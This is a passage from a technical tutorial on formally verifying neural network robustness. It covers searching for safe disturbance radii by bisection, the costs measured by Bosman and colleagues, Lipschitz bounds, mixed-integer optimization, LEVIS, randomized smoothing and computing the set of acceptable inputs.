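If the nominal error is greater than η, no δ passes, so a program that keeps halving δ until a check passes will never stop. Checking δ = 0 detects this case but not a nominal error exactly equal to η. In the two-pixel network with a true value of 0.6, for example, the undisturbed input passes but every positive δ fails. A program that stops when the bracket is narrow relative to its lower end would also run forever, because the lower end stays at zero.

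The remedy is to choose the smallest tolerance worth having and stop the search if that tolerance fails. For a camera with 256 brightness levels, 1/255 is a natural choice, because a ball of smaller radius contains no other image the camera can produce.

The search finds no upper end if the output never leaves the permitted range. Suppose a network's last layer limits its distance estimates to between 0 and 50 metres, the true distance is 25 metres and η is 30 metres. No image can produce an error above 25 metres, so only the cap at δ = 1 stops the doubling.

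Elsaleh and colleagues' published procedure assumes that the lower end passes and the upper end fails, and it checks neither. If the assumption is wrong, the loop still ends, but it may return a lower end that no verifier has proved. Checking both ends before the first halving prevents this.

### Why a single check can take so long

A complete verifier always finishes, because m ReLUs have at most 2ᵐ combinations of on and off. But even a single check is hard in the worst case, because deciding whether any image in the ball breaks the bound is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right hint, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be confirmed this way.

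Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use the list of which ReLUs are on as the hint. Once the list is fixed, every neuron is a linear function, and the question becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The first published proof, from 2017, used the image itself as the hint, but did not show that its pixel values could be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange supplied the missing limit on the number of digits. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network without them needs only one linear program.

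The other half of the proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result is 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. Adding the results gives the number of satisfied clauses, so the output can reach the total number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. The network needs further neurons to rule out inputs such as 0.5, which would allow a statement and its opposite both to count as half true. Sälzer and Lange also repaired this part of the original proof.

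Restricting the network's shape does not help much. The problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it remains NP-complete with only four neurons per layer if the network can be deep. Limiting the total number of ReLUs does make the problem solvable in polynomial time, because it also limits the number of combinations.

For a particular ball, only the unstable ReLUs add cases to the search. Twenty of them have about a million on/off combinations, and forty have about a trillion, but good bounds usually let a verifier rule out most of these in large groups.

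### The slowest checks lie near the safe radius

Well below δ*, the worst-case error is far below η, so even a loose relaxation proves the ball safe. Well above it, many images break the bound and an attack finds one quickly. Just below δ*, the worst-case error is almost η, so the verifier needs nearly exact bounds and many splits. Just above δ*, the images that break the bound may occupy only a tiny part of the ball, which can make them hard for an attack to find.

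In the small network from the first section, where the safe radius for η = 0.15 is 0.12, linear bounds alone are enough to prove any δ up to 0.109 safe, but a check at 0.115 needs a split. A large network may need thousands of splits in the corresponding range. Bisection moves towards δ*, so its later checks tend to be slower, and the last digit of the answer can take longer to compute than all the earlier digits combined.

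### What to do when a check runs out of time

Counting a timeout as a failure is sound, but it can make the returned tolerance much smaller than it needs to be. Suppose the safe radius is 0.3, the bracket runs from 0 to 0.4, and the check at 0.2 times out. The search then discards everything above 0.2 and can return at most a value just below 0.2.

The alternative is to leave the bracket unchanged and test another δ inside it. If 0.3 passes, the result at 0.2 no longer matters. A counterexample at 0.35 would at least lower the upper end. Elsaleh and colleagues handle timeouts this way, changing the direction and step size of the search without moving either end.

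They also make better use of failed checks. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they set the upper end to the counterexample's distance from the original image rather than to the δ under test. In the two-pixel network, a check at 0.5 might return the input (1, 0.31), which would lower the upper end to 0.31 at once.

Counting timeouts as failures makes the search's maximum running time predictable. Eight halvings, each with a one-hour limit, take at most eight hours. A search that tries other values after each timeout has no such maximum unless the engineer sets one for the whole search.

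### What 2,301 searches cost

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements. The team searched for the safe radii of 12 fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST. They excluded images that a network misclassified, which left 2,301 searches. Each search had 200 candidate radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and each check ran on one processor core for at most one hour.

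Their method, k-binary search, runs k checks simultaneously at δ values that divide the bracket into k + 1 equal parts. With k = 1 this is ordinary bisection. If a check passes, every smaller δ must be safe too, so the program cancels any checks still running at smaller values. If a check fails, the program cancels those at larger values. The table shows the results for the 1,147 searches on training images. The theoretical maximum assumes that at most one check goes unanswered, and the last two columns are averages per search.

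| Checks at once (k) | Theoretical maximum of checks | Average checks | Most checks | Timeouts | Memory failures | Elapsed time (s) | Processor time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.68 | 74 | 119 | 5,643 | 9,781 | 10,162 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.78 | 19 | 191 | 131 | 6,717 | 12,750 |
| 4 | 17 | 18.33 | 31 | 1,228 | 140 | 5,574 | 19,582 |
| 8 | – | 28.51 | 54 | 1,677 | 86 | 4,433 | 27,234 |
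| 16 | – | 22.46 | 54 | 217 | 205 | 5,878 | 15,657 |

Ordinary bisection over 200 candidates should take at most 8 checks (log₂(200), rounded up). The actual average was 12.68, and one search took 74. The difference comes from checks that gave no answer because they timed out, ran out of memory or were cancelled. Without them, the average is about 7.5 checks per search, in line with the formula. Across all five values of k, 3,432 of the 107,495 checks timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory.

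Most of the memory failures occurred with k = 1, which is surprising because parallel checks have to share the available memory. Part of the improvement from k = 1 to k = 2 may come from fewer memory failures rather than from the parallel search.

Running eight checks at once cut the average elapsed time from 2.7 hours to 1.2 hours, but it used 2.7 times as much processor time because the program cancelled almost half of the checks. With 16 at once, the elapsed time rose again, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of memory for each check. The radii were the same however many checks ran at once, so the choice affects only the time and computing resources needed. An engineer with one urgent image might run eight checks at once, while one with thousands of images would do better to run many ordinary searches in parallel.

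With k = 2, only 61 of the 2,301 searches ended with an unanswered check between the largest δ proved safe and the smallest δ with a counterexample. In the others, these two values were one step of 0.002 apart. The searches took 4,283 hours of elapsed time in total, or almost two hours per radius, for networks far smaller than those in a car.

The resulting radii varied widely from image to image, which matters when an engineer needs one tolerance for a whole operating range. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test on about 100 images per network found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test with 400 images, it rejected the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test's behaviour with large samples and discrete values, but small departures are also easier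 to detect in a larger sample, so the fit may only be approximate. If it holds even roughly, radii differ by factors more than by fixed amounts, which favours a search that starts by doubling δ and stops at a relative precision.

### Larger and more robust networks

The same method worked much worse on other networks. Bosman and colleagues ran ordinary bisection with α,β-CROWN on graphics processors, again with one hour per check. For convolutional networks that classify traffic signs, 85 to 100 per cent of the searches on test images ended with unanswered checks inside the bracket. The average gap between the largest proved δ and the smallest refuted one was 3 to 12 brightness steps, depending on the network. For networks trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the verifier answered no checks at all for 19 to 62 per cent of the test images.

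Adversarial training, which is meant to make a network more robust, usually made its tolerance harder to prove. For one digit network, the share of searches with unanswered checks in the bracket rose from 5 per cent to 31 or 35 per cent, depending on the training method. Training that takes a verifier's bounds into account can have the opposite effect. On one convolutional digit network, one such method halved the average gap, from 0.012 to 0.006.

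### Reusing work from earlier checks

The checks in a bisection differ only in δ, so starting each one from scratch repeats a lot of work. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much time a solver saves by starting from the results of an earlier run. They wrote each check as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU is on. The solver, SYMPHONY, can reuse the search tree and the extra constraints it derived in an earlier run.

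The first experiment ran 798 checks from scratch on three digit networks and ten images, with a one-hour limit. 474 timed out, 285 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 3 in an error. Timeouts were common partly because many of the δ values were deliberately chosen close to the safe radius. The next table compares average times with and without a warm start, given as ranges across the networks tested.

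| Relation between the earlier run and the new one | From scratch (s) | Warm start (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Different δ, both proved safe | 503–730 | 16–83 |
| Different δ, both with counterexamples | 142 | 731 |
| Different δ, new check had timed out | 3,600 | 341–877 |
| Different image | 1,333–1,804 | 65–295 |
| Different network | 978 | 350 |

When both values of δ were safe, the warm start cut the running time by 89 to 97 per cent. It also settled 191 checks at a different δ that had previously timed out. When both values had counterexamples, it slowed 116 of 120 checks and raised the average time to about five times the original. This slowdown matters less in practice because these checks were short to begin with and a modern verifier would run an attack first. Reusing a run from a different network made 54 checks faster and 43 slower.

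The overall totals are less certain. According to the paper's conclusion, warm starts solved 300 of the 474 timeouts and slowed down 301 of 1,128 cases, by 364 per cent on average. But its breakdown by category adds up to 255 solved timeouts and 212 slower cases out of 2,455. SYMPHONY is a general-purpose solver. Warm starts could help less in a leading network verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which already avoids much of the work they save here.

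Elsaleh and colleagues store ReLU combinations that carry over from larger to smaller balls. Reusing them brings a smaller gain in Marabou, a dedicated verifier. On 1,000 images of digits, it raised the number of radii determined to within 0.001 before the time limit from 160 to 185, but more than 80 per cent of the searches still did not finish.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes a method that stores the final cases of the verifier's search tree. If the verifier split on one neuron and then split one of the halves again, the next check starts from the three resulting cases. Together they cover every possible input, so they are a valid starting point for a larger or smaller ball. The verifier still has to prove each case again, whereas it can apply a stored combination from a larger ball without a new proof. The paper keeps δ fixed and uses this method for checks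 that vary which inputs may change, but the argument also holds when δ changes.

Another approach is to store a proof from the middle of the network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study templates, which are ranges of values at some layer for which the verifier has already proved the output safe. If the values in a new check stay within a template, the verifier can skip all later layers. A template must be wide to cover many checks, but widening it makes more neurons unstable and the template harder to prove safe.

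Their tool, which places templates automatically and omits them when they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. Creating a template takes time, so templates help most when hundreds of checks share one, as with disturbances that affect different groups of pixels. They help less in a bisection on one image, which usually has only about ten checks.

### When to stop and what to record

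A search program should stop when the bracket is narrower than the chosen precision, when the largest possible disturbance passes, when the smallest useful one fails, or when the total time runs out. It should report which of these happened. An engineer assessing a particular camera can stop earlier, once the camera's largest disturbance is at or below the bracket's lower end or at or above its upper end.

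The record should contain the verifier's name and version, both ends of the bracket, the counterexample that established the upper end, and every δ whose check gave no answer, with the time and memory limits that applied. Someone with a faster computer or a better verifier can then retry the unanswered checks without repeating the others.

Readers need both ends to interpret the result. Suppose two searches over the 200 candidate radii both return a lower end of 0.041. In the first, the verifier found a counterexample at 0.043, so a better verifier could hardly raise the tolerance. In the second, every check from 0.043 to 0.069 timed out, and the first counterexample appeared at 0.071. The network in the second search may tolerate far more than 0.041, and more computing time might prove it.

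## Computing the radius without bisection

Bisection checks many overlapping balls, and each check determines only whether one δ is safe. Other methods compute a tolerance directly. The fastest takes a single division, but its result can be far too small. Methods that come closer to the safe radius δ* need much more computing time or give a weaker guarantee.

### Dividing by a Lipschitz constant

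As in the certifiers described earlier, the Lipschitz constant L limits the change in the output to Lδ. If e₀ is the nominal error, every image x′ in the perturbation ball satisfies

|f(x′) − s| ≤ |f(x) − s| + |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ e₀ + Lδ

The error therefore stays within η as long as

δ ≤ (η − e₀) / L

L is the same for every image, so once it is known, each new tolerance takes one run of the network to measure e₀. The engineer needs a proven upper bound on L, because an underestimate makes the tolerance unsafe, while an overestimate makes it smaller than necessary. The further terms in Murray's formula account for rounding errors.

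The simplest upper limit on the network's steepness is the product of the steepness of its layers. With the maximum norm, the steepness of a weighted sum is the sum of its weights' absolute values, because every pixel can move by δ in the direction that changes the sum most. In the two-pixel network, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and each can change by 2δ. A ReLU never enlarges a change. The last layer subtracts one value from the other, which can double the change again, so the product is L = 4. At the input (1, 0), with s = 0 and η = 0.6, the tolerance is 0.6/4 = 0.15.

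The true constant is 2, because the network's formulas in the four quarters are 2x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁ and 0, and the absolute values of the weights in each add up to at most 2. Dividing 0.6 by 2 gives the safe radius, 0.3. The product, 4, is too large for the same reason that interval arithmetic was too loose. Both allow x₁ to rise for one neuron while it falls for the other.

Each additional layer introduces another such factor, because the change a layer amplifies most is rarely the change the previous layer produces. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures this effect on digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer. For a classifier, the correct class's lead over a chosen wrong class replaces η − e₀. The table gives radii in the maximum norm, averaged over 100 images.

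| Method | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.00263 | 0.00007 |
| Proved local constant (Fast-Lip) | 0.02512 | 0.01236 |
| Sampled local constant (CLEVER) | 0.0708 | 0.0717 |
| Nearest counterexample found by an attack | 0.1291 | 0.1484 |

The layer product gives a radius of about a fiftieth of the attack's distance with two layers and about a two-thousandth with three. Both radii are smaller than one brightness step (0.0039), so they would be useless for an ordinary camera.

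Better upper limits exist. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes SeqLip, which accounts for how well the most amplified directions of neighbouring layers line up, and LipSDP, which turns the estimate into a semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices that scales poorly with network size. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) instead builds the estimate from parts of the network and still obtains strict upper limits.

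Even the exact constant can give a needlessly small tolerance, because it is the network's steepest slope over all inputs. In the two-pixel network, dividing by 2 gives 0.3 at both (−1, 0) and (−10, 0), where the safe radii are 0.8 and 5.3. A local constant covers only the slopes inside one ball. Fast-Lip, the method of Weng and colleagues, computes one by first bounding every neuron's input over the ball to find which ReLUs are unstable. For each pixel, it then finds the steepest slope that any combination of the unstable ReLUs could produce, and combines these slopes into one constant. This took about a second or less per image on the networks in the table.

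A local constant is valid only inside the ball it was computed for, so the resulting tolerance cannot exceed that ball's size. Around (−1, 0), any ball with a half-width up to 0.5 lies in the left quarter, where the output is constant and L = 0. The division then sets no limit, and the tolerance is the full 0.5. For a larger ball, L rises to 2 and the tolerance falls to 0.3. Choosing the best ball again requires a search, though a fast one.

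CLEVER avoids the bounds altogether. It measures the slope at randomly chosen points in the ball and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest. On small networks where Weng and colleagues could compute the exact radius, its average estimates were on the safe side, at 0.043 against 0.078 and 0.039 against 0.068. These averages prove nothing about a particular image, because a steep region can be too small for the samples to hit. Consider a network with one pixel:

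f(t) = 100 ReLU(t − 0.09) − 100 ReLU(t − 0.1)

The output is 0 up to t = 0.09, climbs to 1 at t = 0.1 and then stays there. There is a 61 per cent chance that fifty random points between 0 and 1 all miss the climb. If they do, the estimated constant is 0 and the division would allow any disturbance, but the safe radius for a black pixel (t = 0) with s = 0 and η = 0.6 is 0.096.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to language models. It divides an acceptable change in the output's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the output) by a Lipschitz factor.

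### Minimising the disturbance

An optimizer can search for the nearest image that breaks the output bound. The disturbance size becomes the quantity to minimise, and the broken bound becomes a condition. For estimates that are too high, the problem is:

minimise δ  
subject to  
−δ ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ δ for every pixel i  
z = Wh + b for every layer, where h is the previous layer's output (x′ for the first layer)  
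h = ReLU(z) for every hidden neuron  
f(x′) ≥ s + η

Everything here is linear except the ReLU. If a neuron's input z always lies between a negative l and a positive u, a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 can replace the ReLU with four linear conditions:

h ≥ 0  
h ≥ z  
h ≤ ua  
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 1 these force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, which standard solvers accept. A second program with f(x′) ≤ s − η covers estimates that are too low, and the smaller of the two minima is the safe radius. (If the output reaches the limit and then stays exactly there, the minimum is smaller than the safe radius, which is an error on the safe side.)

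The solver uses branch and bound, which maintains an upper and a lower limit on the safe radius throughout the run. The upper limit is the distance to the nearest harmful image found so far. For the lower limit, the solver lets each undecided a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation allows more solutions than the real network does, so no harmful image can be closer than its minimum distance. The lower limit is therefore a valid tolerance at any moment, even if the solver stops early.

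In the two-pixel network, suppose the solver considers disturbances of up to 1 around (1, 0). Both hidden neurons can then receive anything from −1 to 3. Before any branching, the relaxation gives a lower limit of 0.05 on the safe radius. If an attack has already found (1, 0.31), the radius lies between 0.05 and 0.31. Branching on the first neuron shows that it is exactly 0.3. If the neuron is off, the output cannot be positive. If it is on, the lower limit rises to 0.3, and the input (1, 0.3) attains that limit.

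*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) defined the largest tolerated disturbance of a classifier's input this way and solved the programs on many processor cores at once, with speed growing almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to a limit. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tightened the conditions for each neuron and computed better values of l and u beforehand. Its verifier, MIPVerify, found smallest disturbances 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the best earlier verifier. For one digit classifier at δ = 0.1, it also settled every test image: it found counterexamples for 4.38 per cent and proved that the rest had none.

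*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds the optimization into an existing verifier, Marabou. An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample. The modified version, MarabouOpt, records the counterexample's distance and keeps searching, discarding every branch that cannot contain a closer one. The paper compares MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with a bisection that calls the unmodified Marabou. The table shows how many problems each method solved within the two-hour limit for each problem.

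| Task | Problems | MIPVerify | Bisection | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest disturbance, handwritten digits | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| Smallest disturbance, aircraft collision avoidance | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| Largest output, taxiing aircraft | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| Largest output, aircraft collision avoidance | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |

MarabouOpt outperformed bisection on three of the four tasks, but bisection solved twice as many problems on the digits, the task most like deriving a camera's tolerance. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, and the smallest-disturbance problems varied only one of them. Strong and colleagues found it surprising that bisection sometimes did better and left the reason open. One reason may be that an optimizer must use neuron ranges that hold for the largest disturbance it considers, while each bisection check can use the narrower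 ranges for its own ball. In the example above, both hidden neurons were unstable for the optimizer, but both are stable in a check at δ = 0.3, so it needs no branching.

The taxiing networks are perception networks that take 16-by-8-pixel images and estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline. In the taxiing problems, the solver maximised this estimate for a fixed δ, which answers the forward question. MIPVerify took 17.5 seconds per problem on average.

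Bosman and colleagues later returned to bisection because it works with any verifier, so a search can use whichever one suits the network, whereas MarabouOpt required changes inside one particular verifier. Other later work, such as LEVIS, kept the optimization but removed most of the 0-or-1 variables.

### The difficulty of even a rough answer

Finding the exact radius is hard in the worst case, and approximating it can be hard too. Weng and colleagues study the smallest harmful disturbance when its size is the sum of all pixel changes. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This rules out guaranteeing any fixed factor, such as two, for networks of every size. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The proof translates a known hard problem, covering a list of items with as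 few of the given sets as possible, into a network.

The theorem does not cover the maximum norm, and it concerns the worst network rather than a typical one. On the small digit networks above, linear bounds gave radii of 0.031 and 0.023 in less than a ten-thousandth of the exact method's time. These radii are within factors of about 2.5 and 3 of the exact values, respectively.

### LEVIS: balls with a movable centre

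*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) also computes the nearest input that breaks a bound, then uses it to move to a new centre. The paper proposes two strategies.

LEVIS-α looks for one large ball inside the acceptable set. From the current centre, it finds the nearest violating input, then others in perpendicular and opposite directions, and moves the centre to the average of these inputs. It repeats this until the radius stops changing, at which point the ball touches the edge of the set on two nearly opposite sides. The convergence proof assumes that the set is convex. If the set has two parts joined by a bottleneck, the centre can jump back and forth forever, though Chehade and colleagues expect this to be rare.

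LEVIS-β collects many balls. After finding one, it moves to a point near the ball's surface, pushes that point outside the region already covered and computes the next ball there. Searches in different directions can run in parallel.

The tests used a network that predicts generator outputs for a small power grid from three electricity demands, and classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. On the power grid, with the centre fixed at demands of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts, the exact radius in the maximum norm was 16.24, while dividing by the product of layer norms gave 4.52. Moving the centre with LEVIS-α produced radii 3 to 9 times as large as those of the fixed-centre methods. On the digits, most of LEVIS-β's balls had radii below 0.07.

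A larger ball around a different centre does not raise the tolerance of an image the camera has already taken. In the two-pixel network, moving the centre from (1, 0) to (−10, 0) increases the radius from 0.3 to 5.3, but the tolerance at (1, 0) is still 0.3. A movable centre is useful when the operator can choose the working point, as in a power grid, or wants to map the acceptable set.

The fast solver in LEVIS is the part that applies directly to a fixed image. It writes each ReLU as z = p − q and h = p, where p and q are nonnegative and at least one is zero. An ordinary nonlinear solver can handle these conditions without 0-or-1 variables if the product pq is allowed to be as large as 0.00001. A small mixed-integer program then resolves the few neurons for which p and q are both zero. Chehade and colleagues compared this method with a full mixed-integer program on classifiers with 894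 neurons.

| Images | Full program (s) | Fast solver (s) | Speed-up | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.48 | 1.34 | 7.82 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 17.47 | 5.96 | 2.93 | 0.0009 |

The gap is small, but it can make the reported radius too large, which is unsafe. This happens when a nonlinear solver stops at a harmful input that is closer than nearby harmful inputs but not the closest overall. Take f(t) = |t| at t = 1, with s = 1 and η = 1.5. The safe radius is 1.5, because the output reaches 2.5 at t = 2.5. A solver that starts at t = −3 can stop at t = −2.5 and report 3.5. Chehade and colleagues guarantee the closest input only if the neurons keep the on/off states that the nonlinear solver found. Without that condition, the result is an upper limit on the safe radius, like the result of an attack. Before using it as a tolerance, an engineer should have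 a sound verifier check the ball, perhaps after reducing the radius slightly.

### Smoothing a network that outputs a number

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's weights, so it also works for networks that are too large for any verifier. Its guarantee holds with high probability and covers the averaged network, not f. For the one-pixel network with the sudden climb, with noise of strength σ = 0.1, s = 0 and η = 0.6, the averaged output reaches 0.6 at about t = 0.12. At t = 0.11 the averaged network's error is 0.56, which is acceptable, while the original network's error is 1. Averaging also adds a nominal error of 0.17 at t = 0, where the original network was exactly right, so the engineer has to measure the nominal error on the averaged network.

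Besides the bound described earlier, Zhang and Frank give a simpler one that uses only C, the variance of the output under noise, and yields the radius directly:

δ = σ √(ln(1 + η²/C))

Here η is the permitted shift, after subtracting the nominal error, and δ is a Euclidean distance. Around (1, 0) in the two-pixel network, the output under noise of strength 0.1 is twice the noise in x₂, so C = 0.04 and the formula gives a radius of 0.152. The earlier bound, which needs a bisection to solve for δ, gives 0.3, which is the true Euclidean radius.

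An average reacts strongly to a few extreme outputs, so its bounds are weak unless the outputs have known limits. *Detection as Regression* (2020) uses the median instead. If 97.7 per cent of the noisy outputs lie below s + η and 97.7 per cent lie above s − η, where s is the true value, the median stays within η of s for every Euclidean disturbance up to 2σ. This needs no search and already includes the nominal error. The number of samples limits the tolerance. Even if all the outputs in a sample of 5,000 lie below s + η, we can be 99.9 per cent confident only that at least 99.86 per cent of all noisy outputs do, which caps the tolerance at about 3σ.

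Two other methods set a range of acceptable outputs and estimate how often the noisy outputs fall inside it. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) computes the disturbance at which valid outputs still occur with a probability the user chooses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing certificates to continuous, unbounded outputs, using α-smoothing, which discards the most extreme outputs before averaging. Zhang and Frank compared α-smoothing with their own method. For digit rotation, the average radius was 0.120 with α-smoothing and 0.210 with theirs. For the age estimates, α-smoothing reached only 0.817, against the 2.152 given earlier, and its radius was zero for 59 of the 100 photographs.

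These radii are still conservative. In a separate test on the digits with σ = 0.5, attacks on the averaged network needed disturbances about 3.4 times the certified radius on average, excluding 18 images on which the attack reached its search limit. A radius of 0.210 on a 784-pixel image converts to only 0.0075 per pixel in the maximum norm, or about two brightness steps.

A network's zero-noise accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can be smoothed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that classifiers usually need training on noisy images before smoothing gives useful radii, although Zhang and Frank used an existing age network without retraining it. The averaged network is also slow to run. A camera that takes 20 images a second would require 100,000 network runs a second at 5,000 noisy copies per image. Using fewer copies would save time but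 make each estimate less exact, and that extra error must be subtracted from η.

### When to use something other than bisection

| Method | What it returns | When it is preferable to bisection |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | A proved tolerance, often far too small | The network is shallow or has a small constant by design, and many images need a tolerance quickly |
| Proved local Lipschitz constant | A proved tolerance no larger than the ball analysed | A quick safe value is enough, or a later bisection needs a lower end |
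| Mixed-integer optimization | Lower and upper limits at any time, and the exact radius if it finishes | The network is small or few inputs vary, and the nearest counterexample is also of interest |
| LEVIS with its fast solver | A harmful input that is usually close to the nearest one | A bisection needs a good upper end, or the operator can choose the working point |
| Randomized smoothing | A tolerance for the averaged network, with high probability | No verifier can handle the network, and the system has time to run it on many noisy copies |

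## Describing the whole set of acceptable inputs

The safe radius δ* describes the acceptable set with a single number. Most of the set lies outside the ball of that radius, often in directions where the network tolerates much larger disturbances. A description of the whole set would let an engineer give each pixel its own tolerance, or identify which kinds of disturbance are harmless. Methods for computing such a description work for networks with a few inputs, but on images they have so far handled only small patches of pixels.

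### What a single radius leaves out

The two-pixel network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), divides the input plane into quarters, one for each on/off pattern of its two ReLUs. The acceptable inputs in each quarter form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The table lists the four polyhedra for s = 0 and η = 0.6. The areas include only the parts inside the perturbation ball of size 1 around (1, 0), where x₁ runs from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 1.

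| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Quarter | Condition for an acceptable input | Acceptable area in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Right | −0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3 | 1.11 |
| On | Off | Upper | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Off | On | Lower | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Off | Off | Left | None | 0 |

The total acceptable area is 1.29. The largest acceptable square centred on (1, 0) has a half-width of 0.3 and an area of 0.36, or 28 per cent of the total. Only x₂ limits its size. Separate tolerances of 1 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the second give a rectangle with an area of 1.2, which is 93 per cent of the total.

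Such percentages mean less when there are many pixels. With 784 pixels, reducing a ball's radius by 1 per cent leaves 0.04 per cent of its volume. A tolerance very close to the safe radius can therefore look poor when measured by volume.

### Computing the set exactly

For any ReLU network, the preimage of a polyhedron is a union of polyhedra. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) computes it by starting from the permitted outputs and working back one layer at a time. This takes three steps for the two-pixel network.

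1. The output is h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The permitted pairs form a band, −0.6 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.6.
2. Each on/off pattern turns the band into a condition on the ReLUs' inputs, z₁ and z₂. If both are on, z₁ and z₂ equal h₁ and h₂, and the band stays as it is. If only the first is on, h₂ is 0, so z₁ can be at most 0.6 and z₂ can be any negative number. The reverse pattern works the same way. If both are off, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, which lies in the band, so any two negative numbers will do.
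3. Replacing z₁ with x₁ + x₂ and z₂ with x₁ − x₂ gives the four polyhedra in the table.

The third step doesn't require an invertible layer. If a layer computes Wx + b and its outputs must satisfy C(Wx + b) ≤ d, then its inputs must satisfy CWx ≤ d − Cb, even if W maps many inputs to the same output.

The second step takes the most computation, because even three layers of 300 ReLUs can have up to 2⁹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, a number with 271 digits. In experiments with many neurons per layer, Forets and Schilling found that most of the resulting sets were empty, but a program still has to rule them out.

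For a very small network, the exact set can reveal errors far from the training data. Forets and Schilling trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute x²/20 for inputs between −20 and 20, then asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. They found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The true function reaches those values near −45 and 45, and on the two intervals it lies between 234 and 327. Tests near known inputs would not have located these intervals.

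### Why a complete list is out of reach

Deciding whether a ball contains any unacceptable image is NP-complete. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all safe regions is harder still, because a complete list would also give their total size, which earlier work had shown is #P-hard to compute.

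The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many choices of true and false satisfy a 3-SAT puzzle. A fast method for any #P-hard problem could count the solutions of every such puzzle, and therefore show whether each has one. Marzari and colleagues note that even for approximate counts, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish zero solutions from one or more, which would decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

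Random sampling avoids part of this difficulty. If 30 per cent of a domain is acceptable, a few thousand random inputs are enough to estimate that share well, but they do not show exactly where the acceptable inputs end. Practical methods therefore approximate the set, and many use sampling to estimate how much of it the approximation covers.

### Inner and outer approximations

An inner approximation contains only acceptable inputs, though it may leave some out, so a ball that fits inside it is a valid tolerance. A ball inside an outer approximation may contain images that break the bound, because an outer approximation includes every acceptable input and possibly some unacceptable ones.

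In the two-pixel domain, the smallest convex outer approximation is a trapezium with corners at (0, 0.6), (2, 0.3), (2, −0.3) and (0, −0.6). The largest square around (1, 0) that fits inside it has a half-width δ of 0.39. The worst-case error for that δ is 0.78, above the permitted 0.6.

An outer approximation can still yield a tolerance if it encloses the unacceptable inputs, because every input outside it is acceptable. A distance estimate requires two such sets, one enclosing the inputs that produce estimates above s + η and one enclosing those that produce estimates below s − η. Any δ is a valid tolerance if the ball of radius δ around the input intersects neither set.

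### INVPROP: enclosing the inputs behind a set of outputs

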